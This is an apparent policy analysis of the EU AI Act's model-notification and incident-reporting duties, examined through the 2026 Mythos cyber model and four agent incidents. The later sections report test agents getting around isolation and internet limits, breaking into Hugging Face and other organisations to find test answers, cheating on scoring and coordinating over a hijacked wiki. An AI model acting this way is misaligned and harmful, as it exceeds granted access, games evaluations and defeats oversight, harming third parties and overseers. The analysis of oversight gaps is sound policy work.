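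Most of the Code's deadlines come from Article 73, which also sets two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 as the general limit. Article 73 has no equivalent of the Code's five days for cybersecurity breaches. In the text in Springlex's *Article 73* (2024), the 15 days run from when the provider, or where applicable the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident, while under the Code they run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Code's rule is fair to developers, who may know of thousands of accidents without any reason to connect them with their models, but it means that a report about a model can arrive much later than a report about the product that contains it.

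Reports under Article 73 normally go to national authorities, so the AI Office would learn of many incidents second-hand. But under Article 75(1a), added by the July 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report to the AI Office. These include many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The main rules for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so the AI Office will probably receive few reports this way before then.

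### Lessons from older reporting systems

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had reporting systems for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and identified seven dimensions on which such systems differ:

- the policy goal;
- who submits and who receives the reports;
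- the type of incident;
- how far a danger must have developed before it is reportable;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether reporters are anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

Like most mandatory systems, the EU's requires companies to report severe harm to a regulator. It also allows a quick first report with later additions, which Wei and Heim consider suitable for severe AI incidents. Unlike most of the systems they reviewed, it puts violations of rights and threats to safety under one definition, to which the Code adds security breaches.

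The policy goal is harder to get right. A reporting system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same accident, or at accountability, so that those responsible face consequences. Few systems manage both, because people who fear punishment report less. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. The Commission's statement about wrongdoing seems meant to reduce this fear, but the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates providers. Combining these roles is a weakness, because a warning system depends mostly on learning.

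The EU's design departs furthest from what a warning system needs in its treatment of near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near-miss data appears only in item 9, as background to an incident that did happen, so a near miss alone never triggers a report. In other fields, near misses make up most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. These ratios may not carry over to AI. But if even ten failed attacks came before each successful one, a duty to report near misses could reveal a rise in a model's hacking ability well before patients lost their records.

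There are good reasons to leave out near misses. A duty to report everything that might have gone wrong could flood the AI Office, and it is hard to define a near miss for a model that refuses thousands of dangerous requests a day. Most near-miss systems are voluntary. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the US railways copied this system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. If the EU wanted near-miss reports, it would probably have to make them mandatory for a few well-defined cases or give the task to a body that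 cannot impose fines.

The Code also lets the company that has to report decide, in the first instance, whether harm is serious, whether its model was involved and when the incident is resolved. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam that AI helped to carry out and a case in which AI accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The definition doesn't make clear whether stolen money or deleted code counts as serious harm to property, and a provider could plausibly decide that it doesn't.

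Experience elsewhere suggests that companies use such leeway. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents car makers had to hand over, some car makers denied that the faults were safety problems, and one later recalled cars for those same faults. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, so companies did not report thefts even when the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Clear definitions therefore matter even when reporting is mandatory. The Code's rule on reasonably likely links helps when causation is in doubt, but not when it is unclear whether the harm is serious enough.

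Reports from other people could correct some of these judgements, and the Code encourages such reports. In a survey for the European Commission that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. A developer whose model is built into another company's product is in roughly the same position as the manufacturer. A patient who receives dangerous advice from a clinic's AI assistant will most likely complain to the clinic, and neither the developer nor the AI Office will hear of it unless the clinic or its software supplier passes the complaint on.

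## The year without enforcement powers, August 2025 to July 2026

Both duties applied from 2 August 2025, but for the next twelve months the Commission could not punish a company that ignored them. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a model that was much better at hacking than earlier ones. How the Commission found out about the model, and what it could do next, is a good test of the duties.

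### What the AI Office could and could not do

During this year the AI Office could receive notifications, incident reports and the documents that signatories had promised under the Code of Practice. It could also question companies, but they were free not to answer. The powers that make its requests binding started in August 2026 and are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The scientific panel's qualified alerts come under Article 90, in the same part of the Act, so they were also unavailable until then.

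In the meantime, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with providers how they assess and limit systemic risk. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and planned to keep using them after August 2026. A dialogue could in principle cover what a notification leaves out, such as early test results for a model still in training. But the company could choose what to share, and the Commission has not published what it learned.

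### Frameworks, Model Reports and the whistleblower tool

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office two documents that contain much more about capability than a notification does. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models, and the Model Report covers a single model.

| Document | When the AI Office should have it | What it reveals about capability |
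|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Estimated training compute |
| Framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen no later than four weeks after notification and two weeks before release | The capability levels that the company considers dangerous, and a forecast of when it will reach the next one |
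| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | Test results, outside evaluators' reports and the company's reasons for releasing the model |

The forecast is the part of the Framework most useful as a warning. A signatory must define tiers of systemic risk, at least partly in terms of what a model can do, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions. In the earlier example, the company starts a 165-day training run on 1 April and notifies the Commission by 15 April. It would have to confirm its Framework by 13 May, and the AI Office would receive it about a week later, almost four months before training ends.

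However, each company defines its own tiers, and a model can improve a great deal while staying in the same tier. A company that already has a Framework may have nothing new to send when it starts another run. The forecast also depends on the company's foresight, and a sudden leap may well surprise the people who built the model.

The Model Report provides better evidence but comes later. It describes the model and how the company developed it, gives evaluation results with sample outputs, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The European Commission notes that the Code's risk management also covers a model's autonomy and its use in agents. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe the justification no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable.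 It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. These updates partly make up for the provider giving notice of each model only once.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The company sends any outside reports to the AI Office with its Model Report. The European Commission concedes in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most leading evaluators that test models before release are outside the EU.

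No rule gives the AI Office time to read a Model Report before the model goes on sale. The Code also allows a company to redact the report where national security law requires it, which could matter for American developers of models with military uses. The public sees little of the report or the company's safety framework, because signatories need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

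The AI Office also has a source of information that does not depend on the companies. In late November 2025 the Commission launched a tool that lets anyone report suspected breaches of the Act directly to the Office (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, 1 December 2025). An engineer could use it to report that her employer had begun a huge training run without notifying anyone. But the EU's legal protection for whistleblowers did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2026, so she would have taken a greater risk by reporting before then. The tool is also designed for breaches, and a capability leap is not a breach, so if her employer had followed every rule, she would have had nothing to report under the Act even if the model alarmed her.

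### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. By mid-September, Uuk was reporting concerns that GPT-5 did not comply with the Act because OpenAI had not published a summary of its training data or a copyright policy. The Act requires both of every provider of a general-purpose model.

Whether OpenAI had to publish them in 2025 depended on whether GPT-5 was a new model. If it was a further development of a model already on the EU market before 2 August, OpenAI had until August 2027. Outsiders could not easily tell, because that depended on which pre-training run GPT-5 came from, and OpenAI had not published this. The AI Office could ask OpenAI, but for another eleven months it could not compel an answer or impose a fine.

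The dispute was about paperwork on training data, but the same question determines whether a provider has to notify. GPT-5 also shows that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the main run. An official going by these figures would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

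### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of mostly American companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

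A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as dangerously powerful, so independent results matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results within six days. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, and no earlier model had finished. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Mythos Preview also completed more than 70% of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely do beginner-level ones.

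The size of this jump depends on the measure. The average rose by six steps, or about 38%, which looks like fast but ordinary progress. But network owners care most about whether an attack succeeds, and the success rate rose from zero to 30%. That rate is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI also cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

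European officials disagreed about how alarmed to be. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the model had "leaping capabilities in cyber" and that others would soon follow. Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the same hearing that he expected a painful few years but no "doomsday", according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 1 June a news agency report carried by CNA, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*, said the early fears appeared overstated. Even so, Mythos fits the definition of a capability leap for Europe's governments, because they had not planned for it. In its Action Plan three months later, the European Commission listed early awareness of such capabilities as something the EU still needed to secure.

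### When the Commission learned of the model

The Commission's earliest known public statement on its talks with Anthropic dates from 17 April, ten days after the announcement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the talks covered Anthropic's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* quotes him as saying that the Commission was "reaching out" to Anthropic and had received "certain information". On 4 May Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, said officials had met the company for a briefing on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026).

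In these statements, officials mentioned meetings and briefings but never a notification. Anthropic may have sent one that the Commission kept confidential, as it must do with trade secrets, or it may have sent none because it did not intend to market this model in the EU. The phrase "reaching out" suggests that officials had to ask for details after the announcement, but they may already have known of the model.

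A notification would probably not have changed much. Its compute figure would have confirmed that Anthropic was training a very large model, which anyone following the industry would have assumed. Anthropic also might not have known at the time of filing how good the model would be at finding flaws.

The Framework could have been more useful if Anthropic's forecast covered cyber capabilities and proved accurate. Anthropic would have owed a Model Report only when it placed the model on the EU market. According to Regnier, it had not done so in April, but in June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the general public. If that release included the EU, a report was due around then. The forecast, the report and any notification are not public.

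Regnier said that Anthropic had committed itself under the Code to assess and reduce risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". CMS had little doubt that Mythos met the conditions for a systemic-risk model, but was unsure whether the Act applied before the model was on the market, and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the Act applies as early as pre-training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. CMS and Farrell may both be right, because Farrell's argument depends on whether Anthropic had such a plan, which only Anthropic could confirm.

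### Why access took five months

The Commission wanted to test Mythos as well as hear about it. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reports that by 11 May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Anthropic also missed the parliamentary hearing of 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

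Months of negotiation over the type and scope of this access followed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version of the model. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA did not get access to it.

The most obvious explanation is that the AI Office had no power to insist on access, though AISI had no such power either and was among the first to test the model. Regnier promised that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once its enforcement powers started in August. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and a low risk of leaks, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". According to Politico, many of the Office's own officials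 thought it was understaffed.

The American government was probably a bigger obstacle. It initially opposed sharing Mythos with governments outside the United States, according to sources in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's. In June it ordered Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable's release, citing a claimed way to bypass the safeguards, according to CEPS. On 1 July the Commission admitted that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized" and referred to the American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Washington later relaxed its restrictions, though access for foreign institutions remained uncertain for some time.

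A fine of 3% of turnover might persuade a reluctant company to comply, but that is harder when the company's own government forbids it. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but that would not have helped it learn what the model could do.

ENISA helps European organisations defend their networks but, unlike the AI Office, does not supervise AI companies. The Office could learn a lot from ENISA's tests if the two share results, and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has said that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. But the agreement on Mythos gave access to ENISA, and its terms are not public. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Mythos and other frontier models.

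### OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Within days it had offered the Commission access. Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that the offer to the AI Office also included the ordinary GPT-5.5. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI also planned to give the cyber model to vetted security teams at European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and promised briefings with its engineers.

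The Commission welcomed this and said access would help it follow the model's deployment closely. StartupCafe reports that the EU had access by the end of May, but it is not publicly known whether the AI Office ran its own tests or what it found.

The offer shows that a willing company could share a powerful model with the EU quickly and without legal pressure. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to make the offer, because its main competitor was refusing at the time and the offer made OpenAI look like the responsible alternative. But the offer came late as a warning. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 about two weeks before it announced the cyber version, so it was offering the Commission a chance to examine a capability that customers already had. The legal duties did not produce the offer, and OpenAI could have withdrawn it at any time.

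### How much warning Europe had

The first documented warning is Anthropic's own announcement. It gave Glasswing's members a head start on repairs, while most European banks and hospitals had to wait for software companies to send out fixes. Fable 5 was released to the public about two months later, too soon for a hospital that needed three months to close its worst security gaps, although Fable's safeguards were meant to block the most dangerous uses. If Anthropic notified the Commission when it planned the training run, officials could have had several more months' notice, but no particular reason to warn hospitals.

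The duties' coverage was uncertain throughout. Whether they applied to Mythos depended on Anthropic's plans for the European market, but the model was dangerous to Europeans whether or not Anthropic sold it there, because someone in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. The incident duty did not help either, because finding thousands of flaws in order to fix them is not a serious incident.

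The best information about Mythos's abilities came from the safety report Anthropic published with the model and from AISI's tests, both of which were public. Sioli spoke of the AI Office's own "analysis of the model", but her staff had no access to Mythos and must have relied mainly on published results and company briefings. These were enough for her to describe the danger accurately to Parliament a month after the announcement, but they would not have been if Anthropic had kept quiet or exaggerated.

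The warning also had to reach people who could act on it. Two days after AISI published its results, the British government wrote to business leaders about the risk and recommended responses. CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks, also published advice for defenders in April, but the Commission's Action Plan did not come out until 7 July, three months after the announcement. Farrell attributes part of the delay to the several layers between the AI Office's experts and the Commission's leaders, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in April. He proposes direct channels to the president's and Virkkunen's staff for reporting sudden jumps in capability.

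### The promised plan for structured access

In its Action Plan, the European Commission promised a European Blueprint for structured access by the end of 2026. Structured access means that a company gives a powerful model to selected users under conditions, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The Commission complains that companies choose these users by criteria they do not disclose, which may prevent European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from preparing in time. It will write the Blueprint with ENISA, and the document should include:

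- criteria for which European organisations should get access, with separate criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers;
- security requirements for those organisations, so that access does not itself create a risk;
- a mechanism to speed up access, through which companies would also inform the EU early about access programmes they are planning;
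- steps the EU will take if a company or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

The early information is the closest the plan comes to a warning duty. If Anthropic had told the Commission about Glasswing a month in advance, ENISA could have negotiated its place before 7 April rather than after. The last item is clearly a response to the American export restrictions. The Commission also wants to explore joint EU procurement of access.

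The Blueprint will be guidance and will create no new obligations. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that Virkkunen told reporters no new legislation would accompany the plan. The Blueprint will make cooperation easier for willing companies and give European organisations clear security standards to meet, which may answer Law's point about the AI Office's lack of a track record. But it does not address companies that refuse to cooperate, or the possibility that the White House tells them to refuse.

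The Commission also promised to support an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity and should produce early warning signals. It is due in 2027, and until then the EU will depend mostly on evaluators elsewhere. Companies' practices still differ widely. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had waited five months for access to Mythos.

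## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and what reached the AI Office

The Mythos affair was mainly about notification and access. The incident duty got its first real test between July and September 2026, when four cases came to light in which AI agents had used other organisations' computers or websites in ways nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had built the agents in three cases and Anthropic in the other. All four cases began before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

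### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To find the limit of their abilities, it had switched off the mechanisms that normally block risky behaviour, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

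OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained credentials for its messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. METR, a research group that tests advanced models, investigated separately and counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

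Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. The Code's root-cause analysis should contain this kind of explanation, and OpenAI took until 26 August to publish it.

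Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model was behind them. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. The company's staff connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

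OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July heavy activity by agents crashed the internal server that hosted the board. The security team closed a flaw it knew about and rebuilt the server, which wiped the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Its software monitored the models' written reasoning on many other runs, but not on these. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

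On 23 July Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a "notification" from OpenAI. This was a message about an incident, not the notice about training compute that Article 52 requires. At the time, OpenAI described the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more advanced model approaching release. Five weeks later it attributed the break-in mainly to a research model that it had never intended to release. The AI Office's first information may therefore have been wrong about whether the model mainly responsible was due for release, which affects how soon outsiders could have used the new ability and whether the Act applied at all.

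### Anthropic's models and three organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The tests dated back to April and Anthropic had misconfigured them, so the models may not have needed to break out of anything to reach real systems. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

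Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at a task. The number suggests that the company found the break-ins by searching old records rather than catching them as they happened, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. If so, publicity about one company's incident revealed three more that the legal duty had not.

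The case also adds to the British tests of Mythos, because those used a simulated network, whereas by July a later version of the model had acted on real organisations' systems. It is unclear how well those organisations had protected themselves.

### A dormant wiki and a software registry

The third case began earlier than the Hugging Face attack but became public later. DSEwiki, a German-language website for software developers that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it to store results, send each other links and answers, and leave hints for later agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site.

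Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers used the site's revision log to recover deleted pages, and published their findings on 4 September. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Other reports give 17,000 or 18,000 posts, perhaps because they count differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

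On 11 September independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, and had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Both statements appear in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. If OpenAI is right, there was hardly an incident to report. The researchers' account describes an attempted attack, which under the Code would be at most a near miss unless it caused harm.

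OpenAI's agents first wrote on the wiki on 11 May and on the company's internal message board on 12 May, and they used RubyGems the same month. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and it believes that agents carried this habit over to tasks they should have done alone. Its later analysis found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. The three cases may therefore have had a common cause, although OpenAI offered this explanation only for the message board. From reports on all three in May or June, the AI Office could have seen a habit spreading among OpenAI's agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

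### What the AI Office heard, and when

The last column of the table shows the number of days from the start of each incident until the company told the Commission about it. Where the exact date is unknown, the column gives the limit set by the known dates.

| Case | When it happened | When the company noticed | Who made it public | Incident report to the AI Office | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
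| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the developer; OpenAI on 21 July | Yes, probably on 20 or 21 July | 9 or 10 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic told the Commission before publication; a formal report is unconfirmed | At most 120 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before 5 September | Outside researchers on 4 September | Disputed; by 7 September if it exists | At most 119, if reported |
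| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Outside researchers on 11 September | None by 18 September | No report after at least 110 |

The Hugging Face dates depend on an unnamed Commission official, who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". The Indian Express reports the statement in English, and TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reports it in Polish. Both probably describe the same briefing, so they are better evidence of what the official said than of whether it was true. If the official was wrong about the order of events, OpenAI's message could have come as late as 23 July, the day Regnier confirmed it, and the lag would be 12 days.

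In the days before the Commission's new powers began, The Next Web reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". His complaint and the official's statement can both be true if "we" meant Parliament and the public, who do not receive incident reports.

The Commission could have had at most a day's head start on the public, because OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. The attack had been public since 16 July, so the new information would have been the developer's name. Knowing the name helps a supervisor question the right company, but it gives a hospital or a national cyber-security agency almost no extra time. The official also said that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests that it was then relying on what the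 companies chose to tell it. By October it considered that information insufficient and sent formal questions, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as the first test of enforcement.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the Commission within a day of learning that its own models were responsible, well within the five days that the Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. But that was about eight weeks after the first unintended internet access on 26 May, which was part of the same chain of events. OpenAI had no serious incident to report in May, because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. Still, a warning then would have helped Hugging Face far more than one in late July.

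### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the Commission. Regnier answered questions about the case at the Commission on 7 September, the Monday after the researchers published. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, which carries Reuters' text, reported that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on the hijacking of the German website. The Spanish news agency EFE and The Next Web also connected the report with the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the wiki case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems either.

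Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but in his quoted remarks he did not say which incident it concerned. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), based on the Belga news agency, likewise reports that he confirmed "an incident report". He may have meant the message about Hugging Face that he had already confirmed in July.

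There is evidence for both readings. Reporters had asked about the wiki, and he refused to say when the report had arrived, which makes more sense for a new report than for one he had discussed in public six weeks earlier. But Euractiv, writing eleven days later, went through the three OpenAI incidents individually, while the other outlets relied on an answer that named none of them. Euractiv's version seems slightly more likely, but only the Commission or OpenAI could confirm it.

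If Euractiv is right, OpenAI formally reported only one of its three cases, the one with a clear victim. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. This would not necessarily breach the Act, since nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki episode. The Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The Hugging Face attack fits the legal definition more easily. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but thinks future incidents may not be, which leads into the dispute over unreleased models.

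At the same briefing, Regnier told companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. The Next Web takes this as a sign that the Commission is reading the reports for substance. The emphasis on measures follows the wording of Article 55 and suits a supervisor who wants a fault repaired. Someone looking for a capability leap would care more about what the agents did, how much help they had and whether other models could do the same.

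### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, it said the industry should have agreed on standards for reporting such events long ago, and promised a framework within weeks. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), the framework is meant to set criteria for when and how to report incidents in what OpenAI calls a new phase of model capabilities. OpenAI wanted the rest of the AI community to be able to use it too.

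The framework appeared on 16 September in a blog post that also disclosed further cases of misalignment. Euractiv describes it as a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster but mentions no reporting threshold, which is the part that matters most for cases like the wiki. Before the framework came out, The Next Web had singled out the question of whether it would set a reporting threshold for misalignment that causes no damage.

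A harm-based threshold would add little to Article 3(49), and the wiki episode would probably fall below it. A behaviour-based threshold could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or communicates through a channel it should not use. It would have caught the signs that appeared in late May, before the Hugging Face break-in. It would also produce many more reports, most of them about trivial rule-breaking, so OpenAI would need to rank them. The AI Office would mainly gain the kind of near-miss data that the Code leaves out.

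Even if OpenAI chooses its threshold well, the company can change it, and the threshold does not bind Anthropic or Google. Telling the public about an episode is also not the same as filing a report with the AI Office.

OpenAI's earlier promises of 26 August may do more to speed up reporting, because they concern who inside the company finds out, and how quickly. Its monitoring software now alerts researchers and security staff when a model does something dangerous or misaligned. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each pause would create a dated record of when the company became aware of a problem, which the AI Office could request to judge whether a report came without undue delay.

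### How the incidents came to light

None of the four episodes first came to light through a report to the AI Office. Hugging Face's staff caught the attack on their own systems. Outside researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems episodes months after they began, and Anthropic seems to have found its three cases in old test records. The Next Web notes that no monitoring by OpenAI or the AI Office caught the wiki episode, and that a system that depends on the provider noticing a problem first is weak when the provider misses it.

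The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can meet every deadline and still report months after the incident. Poor monitoring may even be legally safer, since a company doesn't have to report incidents it never detects. The duty to keep track of incidents only partly counters this.

The wiki is a more complicated example than The Next Web's argument suggests, because the same article cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything. For at least part of that time, people who knew about the episode chose not to disclose it. Better monitoring would have helped in May, but by August the remaining obstacle was the lack of a clear duty to tell anyone, or of willingness to do so.

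Detection also depended on who the victim was. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could spot the intrusion, contain it and publish an account within days. A dentist's practice or a small supplier of hospital software would be much less likely to notice. European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, warns that a deliberate attack using the same capability would preview what companies everywhere will routinely face. It also points out that almost everything known about the attack comes from the company responsible for it. METR's separate investigation is a partial exception.

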